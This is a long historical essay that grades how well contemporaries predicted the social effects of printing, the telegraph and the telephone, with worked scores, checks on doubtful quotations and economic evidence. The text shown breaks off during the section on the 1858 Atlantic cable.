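# How well contemporaries predicted the social effects of printing, the telegraph, radio, television and the internet

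## How can an old prediction about a new medium be scored fairly?

Printing, the electric telegraph, radio, television and the internet each changed how quickly, cheaply or widely people could send words and pictures to one another. People wrote about each medium when it arrived, and many of them discussed its consequences for governments, armies, trades, schools and family life. Some made contemporaneous predictions, which are dated statements about a medium's effects made before anyone could observe them. Historians and economists have since measured many of those effects. Comparing the predictions with the results should show whether people who live through the arrival of a new medium tend to expect too much of it or too little, or whether their errors have no consistent direction.

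| Medium | Invention | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Printing with movable type (in Europe) | Gutenberg's press in Mainz, about 1450 | Presses in more than 200 towns by 1500 |
| Electric telegraph | First working lines in Britain, late 1830s; Morse's Washington–Baltimore line, 1844 | National networks in the 1850s; lasting Atlantic cable, 1866 |
| Radio | Marconi's wireless telegraphy, mid-1890s | Regular broadcasting from 1920; most American homes by the mid-1930s |
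| Television | Public demonstrations, 1926 | Regular service in London, 1936; most American homes by the mid-1950s |
| Internet | The research network Arpanet, 1969; the World Wide Web, 1989–91 | About half of American adults by 2000 |

Whether a statement counts as a prediction depends on when it was made. A guess about radio and elections counts if it dates from 1922, but by 1950 it is closer to reporting. The telephone is not among the five media, but it came between the telegraph and radio, and it is the best case for testing a scoring method because it has attracted so many forecasts, both real and invented.

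### Direct and derivative effects

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn (1886–1959) studied the social effects of inventions for some thirty years and led the first official American exercise in technological forecasting, published in 1937. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) recounts how he separated an invention's direct effects, which fall on the people who make and use it, from its derivative effects, which are later changes in social and political institutions. In Ogburn's illustration, one car on a city street has no particular social effect, but tens of thousands of cars crossing at one junction cause injuries, which give rise to movements for road safety.

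Ogburn thought the derivative effects greater than the direct ones, and slower. Makers and users change their habits at once, whereas an institution changes only after many people have taken up the invention, and usually under pressure from several other inventions too. He offered some rough arithmetic. If four influences converge on an institution, any one invention accounts for a quarter of the change; if six then converge on the next change down the line, he put the original invention's share at one in ten. (He seems to have added the four and the six. Multiplying the shares gives one in twenty-four, which makes his point more strongly.)

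Ogburn and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan also estimated a median of 33 years between an invention's origin and its readiness for commerce. Institutions change later still, so ten years after the first demonstration is too early to grade a forecast about politics.

Gilfillan gave the stricter definition of an effect in 1945. He defined it as "the difference and remainder" after subtracting what people would have done without an invention, using its substitutes, from what they did with it. A New York merchant who learned the Liverpool cotton price by cable in 1870 would otherwise have learned it from a steamer about ten days later. The cable's effect was therefore the ten days gained and whatever the merchant did with them, rather than the cotton trade itself.

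### The scoring scheme

One scheme serves for all five media. It begins by splitting a prediction into separate claims, because forecasters like to bundle a likely thing with an unlikely one, and a single grade for the bundle hides both. Each claim then gets one of four verdicts:

- *Borne out*: the effect occurred, and the medium was a main cause of it.
- *Partly borne out*: it occurred in a weaker or narrower form, or with the medium as one contributor among several.
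- *Not borne out*: it did not occur, or it occurred for other reasons.
- *Undecidable*: the claim is too loose to fail, or nobody kept the figures that would settle it.

The scorer also grades the size of the predicted effect. A claim is an overestimate if the forecaster expected a larger effect than the one that occurred, and an underestimate if they expected a smaller one. Each grade applies to a named effect at a named date, because the same claim can be too high for 1930 and too low for 1990. A claim can be right and still be an underestimate, as when someone expected the telegraph to speed up the news a little. If the forecaster gave a date, the scorer separately grades the timing as too soon, too late or about right.

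The last item is a list of each medium's missed effects, meaning large effects that no known contemporary predicted. This list is provisional because someone may still find an overlooked prediction.

### A worked example: Carty's world telephone

John J. Carty (1861–1932) knew telephone technology about as well as anyone alive. He became chief engineer of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) in 1907. *Biographical Memoir of John Joseph Carty* (Jewett, 1936) credits him with driving the work that produced the first telephone line across the United States and the first transmission of speech by radio to Paris, both in 1915. In February 1920 he addressed the National Research Council in Washington. The Washington Herald's *Wireless Talk Over World Will Bring Universal Peace, Telephone Expert Predicts* (1920) reports that he promised a wireless system within "a comparatively few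 years" that would let subscribers on different continents talk as easily as neighbours in one town. He said it would lead to "a common tongue or common understanding of languages" and end war.

Carty made this forecast more than once. In *World-Telephone to Level All Barriers and Bring Common Brotherhood of Man*, an undated newspaper article, he was more exact about the language: other tongues would survive, but everybody would also understand the one "that we Americans talk". The wording that later writers usually quote is also undated. Elon University's web page of old telephone predictions prints it directly after a remark Carty made in 1891, so a hasty reader will date both to that year. The date matters because intercontinental speech by radio would have been a bold guess in 1891, but Carty's own engineers had already achieved it by 1920.

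| Claim | Kind of effect | Verdict | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls between continents as easy as calls within a town | Direct | Borne out | About right | Too soon |
| A common language | Derivative | Partly borne out | Overestimate | No date given |
| An end to war | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate | No date given |

Commercial service between New York and London opened in January 1927, and Time's *Science* column printed the good mornings exchanged by AT&T's president and the head of the British Post Office. The Empire Club of Canada's *Voices Across the Sea* later described radio telephone links radiating from both American coasts "to all corners of the earth". So a world system of a kind followed within a few years. But Carty had promised calls as easy as local ones, and for decades a transatlantic call went through operators at a price few people could pay. New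 Yorkers could not dial London directly until 1970. By Carty's standard of ease, "a comparatively few years" was out by nearly half a century, and by then much of the traffic ran through cables rather than by wireless.

The language claim is harder to score. English has become the usual second language of science, aviation and trade, though most of the world's people still do not speak it. The British Empire, American economic weight, Hollywood and compulsory schooling would have spread English even without intercontinental telephone calls. After Gilfillan's subtraction, the telephone's share is probably small, but nobody can measure it. Carty's alternative wording, a common "understanding of languages", is too vague to score.

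Carty's prediction of an end to war can be scored without any subtraction. Nineteen years after his speech, a second world war began between countries that had been able to telephone one another for years. Telephones may have prevented a few wars, but that wouldn't make his prediction correct, because he said war would end.

### Measuring what happened

Direct effects can mostly be measured by counting. Elon University gives nearly 600,000 telephones in the Bell system in 1900 and 5.8 million in 1910, and no one disputes that people used them for conversation. Derivative effects are harder to attribute to a single invention. Early commentators expected the telephone to let people move out of the cities. Americans did move out, but streetcars, cars and cheap suburban land also encouraged this. Godin lists Ogburn's explanations of why such effects are hard to trace: they are far removed from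 the original invention, several causes produce them together, and a single invention influences many different things. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) quotes the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who collected early forecasts about the telephone and thought "aft-casts almost as hard as forecasts".

The best remedy is a natural experiment, a comparison in which chance or geography, rather than anyone's choice, decided who got a medium first. Media arrive unevenly. Fortune's *TV's Time of Trouble* (1951) reported that 29 of the 47 American markets with a network connection had only one station. But stations went early to large and prosperous cities, so a plain comparison of places with and without television mostly measures the difference between large cities and small towns. A researcher needs an accident, such as a hill that blocks the signal to one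 valley and not the next, or the order in which a licensing office happened to process its files. If the places that got the medium early and those that didn't were otherwise alike, and were changing in the same way before it arrived, then a gap that opens between them afterwards estimates its effect.

A natural experiment compares places with one another, so even a clean one cannot detect a change that reached all of them. The boldest predictions concern changes of this kind. If television altered how parties choose presidential candidates, it also did so for people in a valley where a hill blocked the signal. Grades for predictions about the character of national politics therefore deserve less confidence than grades for predictions about a county's turnout or a town's test scores, because they rest much more on historians' judgement and less on firm numbers.

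### Why old forecasts are poor material

A badly made prediction cannot be scored fairly, even with good outcome data. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) investigated how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been, for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). He gave seven reasons why past forecasting exercises teach so little about this.

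The first obstacle to fair scoring is vagueness. Some old forecasts are precise enough to check easily. A forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and one from 1972 put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million in the same year. The true figures were about 6.1 billion and 370, so both forecasts were a little high. A vaguer forecast, from 1964, was that "a central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This may describe the internet, but Muehlhauser points out that the date on which it came true shifts by decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. Another 1964 forecast was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be available between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no indication of what accuracy would count as reliable.

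A precise forecast can still be hard to score if nobody recorded the outcome. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. Researchers found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to guess the number.

Forecasters also rarely stated how sure they were, so one cannot check their calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches results. Someone whose claims come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each 90%. Carty's wording gives some indication of his confidence. In the undated article, he had "no doubt whatever" that telephones would some day reach every part of the world, but he wrote only that he believed his prediction about the brotherhood of man. It would be slightly unfair to him to grade the two claims as equally confident.

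Muehlhauser also complains about the lack of a baseline. A forecaster can build a good record by predicting easy things, so a correct forecast proves little unless it is compared with one from a simple method, such as extending the existing trend. When Carty made his telephone claim in 1920, the trend had already come most of the way to what he claimed.

Incentives for accuracy were weak too. Muehlhauser found that the people who made or funded even the most prominent long-range studies had not checked how accurate they were. Individual forecasters often had an incentive to be inaccurate. Carty, for example, worked for a company that sold telephone service, though Jewett's memoir suggests he was sincere, describing "a passionate belief in the value of the communion of mind with mind".

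The remaining two reasons concern what one can conclude from an existing record. Hardly any study has shown why some forecasters did better than others, since none of the usual evidence comes from a randomised trial. Past forecasters also answered different questions and had different training from the people who now want to learn from them. These are good reasons to be cautious about any overall score, but scoring is still useful. Vague and uncheckable claims are recorded as undecidable, and the proportion of such claims is itself worth knowing.

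### Survivorship, and quotations nobody said

Muehlhauser also observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. Writers who think it feasible list a few forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. Both lists suffer from survivorship bias, because people remember striking predictions and predictions about media that succeeded. American Heritage draws on one such collection, *The Experts Speak*, whose editors, Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky, set out to collect experts' mistakes.

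Forecasts about media that failed are harder to find. In 1893 an entrepreneur in Hungary, Theodore Puskas, began sending news, share prices and concerts to subscribers by telephone, and the service eventually had more than six thousand subscribers. An admirer wrote that the "Pleasure Telephone opens out a vista of infinite charm". Radio put it out of business, and few people now recall the forecasts that went with it. Such forecasts would make a useful comparison group, but nobody has collected them as keenly as those about media that succeeded.

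A worse problem with many of the famous failures is that nobody can find the original. The best known is a report from 1876, in which a committee of Western Union, the telegraph company that dominated the American market, supposedly advised against buying Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. The report calls the idea of a telephone in every city "idiotic on the face of it". Wondermark's *True Stuff*, a history column that builds on research by Phil Lapsley, found no trace of the text in any document up to 1950. The text seems to have first appeared in print in 1968, in an engineering journal, after Richard C. Levine pieced it together from two versions then circulating among engineers in Boston. The usual story also has the committee reporting to Chauncey Depew as president of Western Union, but Depew was a railway lawyer and not the company's president.

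The document is spurious, but the refusal behind it probably happened. The figure of $100,000 rests on one recollection from 1915, by Bell's assistant Thomas Watson. Depew recalled in 1924 that William Orton, the real president of Western Union, had talked him out of investing in Bell by calling the patent worthless except "as a toy". Orton added that if the device had any value, Western Union already owned a prior patent, that of Bell's rival Elisha Gray. The company then bought competing patents and hired Thomas Edison to design a better telephone. A press clipping from those years, the New York Graphic's *Telegraph and Telephone*, announced a tentative contract with Edison for one. According to Broadband Breakfast, the company later settled with Bell and left the telephone business. Wolff (1976), in *Innovation*, concluded that the refusal "wasn't so ridiculous after all". Orton misjudged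 a patent fight and a rival, which is very different from seeing no use for the telephone.

President Rutherford B. Hayes's supposed remark that the telephone was an amazing invention but "who would ever want to use one of them?" is spurious on present evidence. Elon University prints it as fact, and President Obama repeated a version in a speech in March 2012. O'Toole (2012), in *Quote*, traced the line to 1939, when the oil executive Howard Pew attributed it to President Ulysses S. Grant in a speech on short-sighted remarks about technology. The earliest version O'Toole found that names Hayes dates from 1982 and is set in 1876, the year before Hayes took office. Hayes had a telephone in the White House by 1879.

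Darryl Zanuck, the head of the film studio Twentieth Century-Fox, is supposed to have said in 1946 that people would soon tire of staring at a "plywood box" every night. *Quotes Z*, on the reference site Terra Media, gives the year but marks the line "source unknown", so it is doubtful, though not disproved, and can't be scored fairly. A similar remark by Jack L. Warner, of Warner Bros., can be scored because it is documented. Film Bulletin (1952) reported that he told an audience his industry had seen television "begin to settle down, to level off". About a third of American homes had a set that year, and nearly nine in ten had one by 1960.

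Lord Kelvin's "radio has no future", usually dated 1897, is doubtful for similar reasons. Neither American Heritage nor Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007) gives a source, and Futility Closet's list also has Kelvin dismissing X-rays as a hoax in 1883, twelve years before their discovery. OpenMind reports that he never made the often-quoted 1900 declaration that physics was finished. His documented view of the telephone was rather good as a prediction. According to *The Future of Transoceanic Telephony* (1942), he said on seeing Bell's telephone in 1876 that better apparatus would carry speech to a listener "hundreds of miles distant". That does not show what he thought of radio twenty years later, but it fits poorly with the caricature of him as a man who dismissed new inventions.

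In all four stories, an eminent person expected too little of a new medium. Anyone who judged the past by them would conclude that contemporaries underestimate new media, but much of the evidence would be stories told by after-dinner speakers. A quotation is therefore graded only if it has a dated source close to the speaker.

Failed predictions are easy to find, and most were backed by reasons. In April 1922 A. H. Griswold of AT&T argued in the company's *Bell Telephone Quarterly*, under a heading that contained the word "never", that radio could not replace the wired telephone. He quoted the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, who called person-to-person radio telephony "a perfectly hopeless notion". Griswold's case was careful. New York alone handled 100,000 calls a minute at busy times, and a colleague estimated in the same journal that October that the airwaves in any one region could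 carry perhaps 25 two-way conversations at once. A radio set for each subscriber might cost thousands of dollars, while the entire wired system cost less than $200 per telephone. Griswold accepted that radio had a future in broadcasting and in talking to ships, aircraft and perhaps other moving stations. Cellular networks eventually removed the limit on numbers by reusing the same frequencies in small areas a short distance apart, and cheap electronics removed the limit on cost. Griswold's claim was still true in 1950, but he worded it as a forecast for all time, and that forecast was wrong.

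## What did people expect of printing, and what did it do?

As far as historians know, nobody in the fifteenth century wrote about the future of printing as plainly as Griswold did about that of the radio telephone. Explicit forecasts are rare throughout the first century of print, so historians mostly have to infer people's expectations from their praise, complaints and attempts to control the presses. A churchman who asked his ruler to ban printing evidently expected it to do harm, and his reasons show what sort. These inferences are less certain than with Carty, though, because people also complain about things they don't expect to matter much.

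Judgements made after the fact don't count as predictions. The best known is by the English philosopher Francis Bacon, who in 1620 named printing, gunpowder and the compass as the inventions that had changed the whole world. He had 170 years of results to look back on. *What is an Incunabulum?* quotes Martin Luther's remark that printing was God's highest gift for spreading the Gospel, but he too was speaking after the fact, since printers had already carried his own writings across Germany.

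*Divine Art, Infernal Machine*, by the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein (2011), is the fullest guide to early opinion of printing. She found that praise far outweighed complaint in Europe, and judged the familiar stories of hostile monks and crowds crying witchcraft to be baseless. But she pointed out that opponents of the press were at a disadvantage because its supporters had the best means of publicity. Much of the praise comes from prefaces to printed books, whose writers had an interest in selling them.

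### Cheap books

Giovanni Andrea Bussi, bishop of Aleria in Corsica, edited texts for the first printers in Rome. In 1468 he called printing a holy art and wrote that even the poorest could now build a library. Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*, an essay by the historian Alexander Lee, also cites the humanist Benedetto Brugnoli, who said that twenty men could print more books in a month than a hundred could once copy in a year, a gain of more than sixtyfold in output per worker. Brugnoli was describing a direct effect he could already see, while Bussi was guessing who would benefit.

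Bussi was right about the direction of prices. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, reports that the real price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. It then fell much more slowly, to perhaps a sixth of its pre-Gutenberg level by 1800. Printers produced about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years and almost 200 million in the next hundred, so average yearly output rose about fivefold.

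Some of that growth would have come without printing. Universities had been speeding up copying since the thirteenth century by renting out popular books in sections, so that several students could copy the same text at once. Buringh and van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, estimated western Europe's output of manuscripts and printed books over thirteen centuries and found average growth of around 1% a year. At that rate, output would only have doubled in the time it actually took to rise fivefold.

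The poorest did not get their libraries. In the accounts of one Spanish merchant family, freight and insurance on 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo cost thirty days' wages for a skilled craftsman. Thomas Platter, a Swiss boy who wandered from school to school in the early 1500s, remembered one where nine teachers lectured in the same room at the same hour. Nobody there had a printed book, so the teachers had to dictate each text before they could explain it. Platter's later life is the best evidence for Bussi's view. He worked as a rope maker to pay for books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and eventually became a schoolmaster and printer. Most buyers, however, were merchants, lawyers, officials and other townspeople of some means.

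Buringh and van Zanden's literacy rates can't show that cheap books taught more people to read, because the rates are themselves derived from the number of books. According to the data site Baselight, they calculated the rates from books per person, after allowing for the fall in prices. They assumed that a 10% cut in price raises purchases by about 14%, and in effect attributed the rest of the growth to new readers. The resulting figures show literacy rising, and Buringh and van Zanden suggest that this, along with lower prices, probably explains the growth in book output after 1450.

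### Faulty texts and perishable paper

Niccolò Perotti, archbishop of Siponto and a rival of Bussi's, had also thought printing a great benefit to mankind, until he saw Bussi's 1470 edition of Pliny's *Natural History*, which was full of mistakes. In a letter of 1470 or 1471 he complained that men of little learning could now publish whatever they liked in hundreds of copies. He proposed that the pope appoint a competent scholar to check every text before the Roman printers issued it. History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship* quotes the historian Martin Davies, who says that Perotti had himself in mind for the post.

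Nothing came of the plan, but Perotti soon had the chance to do better when he edited Pliny for the same printers in 1473. According to *The First Call for Press Censorship* (1988), another humanist, Domizio Calderini, responded by accusing him of corrupting 275 passages and added that four hundred copies were evidence of it.

Perotti's fear was reasonable. The first printed edition of Ovid, published in Bologna in 1471, was very inaccurate, but it displaced a far better edition published in Rome a few months later because it came first. A worse case was the Greek New Testament that Erasmus of Rotterdam published in 1516, whose poor text later editors reproduced for centuries. But printing also made mistakes easier to find. When the Florentine scholar Angelo Poliziano compared manuscripts of Pliny, he recorded the differences against Perotti's edition, despite its faults, because other scholars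 could consult the same pages.

Johannes Trithemius, abbot of Sponheim in Germany, doubted that printed books would last. According to the blog Purple Motes, he called printing marvellous, had his own works printed and built up his abbey's library from 40 books to 2,000, many of them printed. But in *In Praise of Scribes*, which he wrote in 1492 and had printed in 1494, he urged his monks to keep copying by hand. He argued that writing on parchment would last a thousand years, while a paper book might last two hundred at most. This is the closest the early literature comes to a dated forecast, and it was wrong. Printers of his time used paper made from linen rags, which keeps very well, and most surviving copies of Gutenberg's Bible are on paper. Trithemius had no way to test how paper aged, and he also wanted monks to keep copying because he thought it good for their souls.

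Erasmus earned his living from the press, but in the 1520s he added a passage to his *Adages*, a collection of annotated proverbs, complaining about the swarms of new books reaching every corner of the world. He wrote that it was easier to become a printer than a baker. He feared that the quantity of new writing would lure readers away from the ancient writers. That did not happen for a long time. The same presses also printed cheap editions of their works, and Latin remained the core of a European education for another three centuries.

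### Heresy and the papacy

The most hostile early critic was Filippo de Strata, who copied manuscripts in a religious house on the Venetian island of Murano. Between August 1473 and December 1474 he wrote a Latin plea asking Doge Nicolò Marcello to banish printing from Venice. Alongside abuse and a scribe's resentment of German competitors, it contains a fairly coherent set of expectations. He thought printers cared only for profit and would therefore publish careless texts and love poetry, leaving readers worse taught and more immoral. He also expected cheap Italian Bibles to tempt ignorant people to interpret scripture without a priest, which would lead them out of the faith.

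The Doge did not act on this. Venice had encouraged its printers from the start, and by 1500 they had published more than 4,000 editions, about a seventh of Europe's total.

Other authorities shared the worry about religion, and their orders are better evidence of it than private letters, because enforcing a rule takes effort. In 1479 Pope Sixtus IV authorised the University of Cologne to police the local book trade. In 1485 Berthold von Henneberg, archbishop of Mainz, moved to stop anyone in Gutenberg's city from publishing German translations that university scholars had not approved. He too praised printing as a divine art, but he thought that uneducated readers would misunderstand scripture. In May 1515, two and a half years before Luther published his theses against indulgences, the Fifth Lateran Council decreed that a bishop or inquisitor must approve every book in Latin Christendom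 before it was printed. The penalties were excommunication, a fine and the burning of the stock.

Luther's 30 publications of 1517 to 1520 sold over 300,000 copies, but those sales don't show how much printing contributed to his success. Towns with presses were also richer, larger and more literate, and might have turned Protestant without them. To isolate the effect of the press, the economist Jared Rubin used each town's distance from Mainz. The method of casting metal type was a trade secret, and most of the men who knew it had learned it from Gutenberg, his partners or their apprentices. They spread outwards from Mainz, so towns farther away were less likely to have a press by 1500. If distance from Mainz had no other bearing on religion, it can serve as what economists call an instrument, a variable that separates the effect of the press from that of wealth, size and literacy.

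Rubin (2014) used this method in *Printing and Protestants* and found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. In a 2012 draft, he estimated the effect at 52 points in 1530 and 44 in 1560. The decline makes sense, since presses became common everywhere and princes increasingly decided their subjects' religion.

The weak point is the assumption about distance, because Mainz lies among German-speaking towns, many of them self-governing, where Luther's message might have gained support anyway. Rubin controls for many such differences but cannot control for all of them. Mainz and Cologne are also clear exceptions, since both stayed Catholic even though Cologne was one of the main printing centres of the Holy Roman Empire. Pettegree and Hall warn in *Reformation and the Book* that the close tie between print and Protestantism in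 Germany may not hold for other countries. Still, even if the effect were only half the size Rubin estimates, Filippo and Archbishop Berthold would have worried about the right thing. If anything, they expected too little, because they feared scattered errors among the ignorant, whereas professors and preachers led a permanent division of the western church.

Protestants went too far in the other direction. Eisenstein shows that many of them took the invention as a sign that the Antichrist, whether Turk or pope, would soon fall and that the last days were near. The English historian John Foxe argued in his *Book of Martyrs*, published in English in 1563 and enlarged in 1570, that either the pope must abolish printing or printing would eventually root out the pope. Foxe had watched half of Europe leave the Catholic Church and expected the trend to continue, but it stopped, partly because Catholics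 could print too. The papacy had been among the printers' best early customers, ordering indulgences and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks.

### The growth of cities

Nobody seems to have expected printing to make cities grow. Dittmar tested whether it did, using historians' population estimates for each century. Printers had set up in 205 of 1,811 European towns by 1500. Those towns had grown no faster than others between 1400 and 1500, after he adjusted for size, location and government. But by 1600 they were about 21% larger than they would have been if they had grown since 1500 at the same rate as similar towns without a press.

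Dittmar then used distance from Mainz as his instrument, as Rubin later did. This gave a much larger estimate of 78%, but the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a tripling of the population. As a check, he repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none of these gave a significant result. It is therefore fairly certain that printing increased city growth, but uncertain by how much. Printing accounts for 18% of city growth in the sixteenth century by the smaller estimate and 68% by the larger.

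The gains went mostly to ports. Port cities with early presses grew several times as much as ports without them, although the comparison covers only 16 cities with presses and 29 without. Dittmar found no clear effect away from the sea. He attributes the difference to trade, because ports had the most use for people with the commercial skills that printed books taught. From 1478 printers sold textbooks of commercial arithmetic, which taught students to calculate interest, profit shares and exchange rates, and after 1494 they also sold guides to double-entry bookkeeping.

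Dittmar's natural experiment can't show how much richer printing made Europe as a whole. Early modern cities had more deaths than births, so they grew by attracting migrants, and cities with presses may have drawn some people who would otherwise have lived in other towns. Dittmar argues that this displacement was small. Economists who have looked for an effect on productivity across whole countries have found none.

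### How much did the press itself cause?

Eisenstein made the classic case that printing had a large effect in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). When scribes copy a text, each copy adds errors, so knowledge tends to decay. Printing gave hundreds of readers in different places the same page, map or table of planetary positions. They could compare it with what they saw and send in corrections for the next edition, so knowledge began to accumulate. On this view, the stability of printed texts, which she called fixity, helped make modern science possible.

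The historian Adrian Johns disagreed in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He argued that early printed books were neither uniform nor trustworthy. Printers pirated one another's work and altered texts during a print run, and a reader in seventeenth-century London had good reason to doubt that a book was what its title page claimed. Readers came to trust print only after guilds, licensers and learned societies had set and enforced rules of conduct. Johns concluded that fixity came from how people used presses over a long period, and that a different society might have used the same machine differently. He also stressed that handwritten copies kept circulating for well over a century after printing began. The two historians debated the question in the *American Historical Review* in 2002 without reaching agreement.

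The history of the early editions supports Johns on reliability. The bad Ovid shows that a press could make an error as permanent as a correct reading. Dittmar's results also suggest that setting mattered a great deal, since printing did much for ports and little for inland towns. Dittmar's later study, *New media, competition and growth*, traced more than 7,000 printing firms and found that when an owner died early, new firms entered and competition in that city rose permanently. The structure of a city's book trade therefore depended partly on chance.

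Even so, the press was more than a minor cause. Book prices fell by two-thirds within fifty years, well before the institutions that Johns describes existed, and those institutions would have had little to regulate without so many printed copies. Printing and the rules around it worked together and were both necessary, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. The scores below therefore don't measure printing's exact share.

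### Scores and missed effects

| Claim | Kind of effect | Verdict | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even the poorest can own a library (Bussi, 1468) | Direct | Partly borne out | Overestimate |
| Unsupervised printers will spread corrupt texts (Perotti, 1470–71) | Direct | Partly borne out | Overestimate |
| Printers will put scribes out of work (Filippo, 1470s) | Direct | Borne out, but over more than a century | About right |
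| Lay people reading scripture will fall into heresy (Filippo, 1470s; Mainz, 1485) | Derivative | Borne out in northern Europe, not in Venice | Underestimate |
| Cheap love poetry will spread vice (Filippo, 1470s) | Derivative | Undecidable | – |
| Paper books will last 200 years at most (Trithemius, 1490s) | Direct | Not borne out | Underestimate of print's durability |
| New books will drive out the ancient authors (Erasmus, 1520s) | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
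| Printing will root out the papacy (Foxe, 1560s) | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |

Only Trithemius gave a number of years, so there is little basis for grading the predictions on timing. The verdict on the heresy prediction depends on counting Protestantism as heresy, as Catholic authorities did.

The growth of trading cities is the best-measured effect of printing that contemporaries failed to predict. Writers of arithmetic books knew that merchants would find their books useful, but no known writer expected ports to grow as a result.

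Science is a more doubtful case because of the dispute between Eisenstein and Johns. The early admirers of printing hoped for better and safer copies of Pliny and Ptolemy, but they did not suggest that readers who compared those copies would find the ancients wrong about the heavens. Sixteenth-century writers who praised the press alongside new stars and new continents were describing a change that had already begun.

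Contemporaries also failed to foresee standard national languages. Archbishop Berthold came close to denying that German could become one when he claimed, in his order against translations, that it was too poor a language to express what Greek and Latin authors had written. The book trade of his day gave him some support, since 72% of the books printed before 1501 were in Latin. Within decades of Luther's break with Rome, German books on religious and secular subjects were widely available, and competition between the churches was pushing printers towards a common written German. The press had already existed for seventy years when Luther broke with Rome, so it enabled this change more than it triggered it.

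The grimmest omission from contemporaries' predictions was witch-hunting. European courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was old, but the theory that they conspired with the devil was newer, and few people outside a small circle of theologians and inquisitors knew of it until printers began publishing it. The main handbook was the *Malleus Maleficarum* by the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer. In his *Introduction* to an English translation, Mackay dates the book to 1486 and says it played a major role in the persecutions.

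The statistical evidence points the same way but is weaker than the evidence on cities or Protestantism. Across 553 central European towns, the odds of a first witch trial were about 30% higher when nearly three editions of the *Malleus* had appeared in the previous ten years than when one had. But trials were no more likely near the places that printed it. The number of recent editions was the same for every town in a given year, so the book's influence is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Trials in neighbouring towns had a clearer effect, and some judges in those towns had learned their methods from the *Malleus*.

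Filippo and Perotti worried about what ignorant or greedy people would print, and the censors worried about heresy. None of them considered the harm that a learned book approved by the authorities could do. Early copies of the *Malleus* carried a papal bull and an endorsement in the name of the theologians of Cologne. Sixtus IV had authorised their university to police the press a few years earlier.

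## What did people expect of the telegraph, and what did it do?

Printing made it easier to produce copies of a text, but the copies still travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans on 8 January 1815, two weeks after diplomats in Ghent had signed a peace treaty. News of the treaty had not reached them because the fastest sailing ship took seven weeks to bring word from London to Louisiana, according to Revolutions in Communication (2023). Fifty years later, telegraph operators could have relayed the same message in under an hour. Signal towers and carrier pigeons had already carried news faster than a horse, but only in short messages on a few routes. The electric telegraph made it routine for news to arrive ahead of any person or cargo.

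Forecasts are much easier to find for the telegraph than for printing. One of the earliest is in a letter the inventor Samuel Morse wrote to the American congressman Francis Smith on 15 February 1838, six years before he opened a working line. Morse predicted that wires would soon carry news across the land at the speed of thought, making "one neighborhood of the whole country". He also warned that speculators who monopolised the wires might enrich themselves and bankrupt thousands, and he wanted the government to keep control. Congress paid for his line between Washington and Baltimore but refused to extend it, so private companies built the rest. In 1866 Western Union absorbed its last large rivals and gained the kind of monopoly Morse had warned about, though it did not cause bankruptcies on the scale he feared.

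As predicted, the telegraph made the country one neighbourhood, at least for news. In 1841, before the telegraph, Cleveland's newspapers reported President Harrison's death after five days, and those in St. Louis after nine. During the 1840s the telegraph cut the usual delay in Washington news reaching the Midwest by about a week. Country weeklies that could not afford telegrams also benefited, because they copied news from the city dailies, which the post office delivered to them free. If the prediction also implied goodwill, that part was wrong, since the Civil War followed.

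### The cable of 1858

In 1843 Morse predicted "with certainty" that telegraphy would cross the Atlantic, according to American Heritage's *1858 One Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago*. In *Walden* (1854), Henry David Thoreau remarked that Maine and Texas might have nothing important to communicate, and that the first news through an Atlantic cable might be of a princess with whooping cough. Cyrus Field, a New York businessman, began raising money for the cable that same year, and on 5 August 1858 he announced from Newfoundland that it was down. Thoreau was not far off about the first news, as the first official message was a greeting from Queen Victoria to President Buchanan. Its 98 words took sixteen and a half hours to transmit.

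Few people shared his mood that August. Ministers across America preached on a psalm about a line going out through all the earth. The Times of London declared that nobody since Columbus had so enlarged the sphere of human activity, a sentence that Field's brother Henry later put on the title page of *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph*. New York's mayor, Daniel Tiemann, told the city council that the cable announced "the reign of lasting peace and good-will to all men". In their official account, which McClenachan compiled as *Detailed Report of the Proceedings Had in Commemoration of the Successful Laying*, the council's committees expected the cable to bring political revolutions that would probably be bloodless. The journalists Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick went furthest, writing in *The Story of the Telegraph*, published that year, "It is impossible that old prejudices and hostilities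 should longer exist".

Speeches at a celebration are weak evidence of what people believed, since nobody there had money at stake on world peace. When the committees described the cable's most immediate influence on New York, they wrote about commerce. Some newspapers were more specific. *Yesterday's Great News*, a Brooklyn newspaper article in the Whitman Archive, quotes the Tribune's estimate that the cable company would earn at least 20% a year. It also quotes the Courier and Enquirer, whose editor expected daily news from Europe to end needless shipments of gold and moderate financial crises. A second Brooklyn article in the archive looked forward to a lasting union of England and America, but its writer thought that an immense majority of people would never get "one iota of personal benefit" from the cable.

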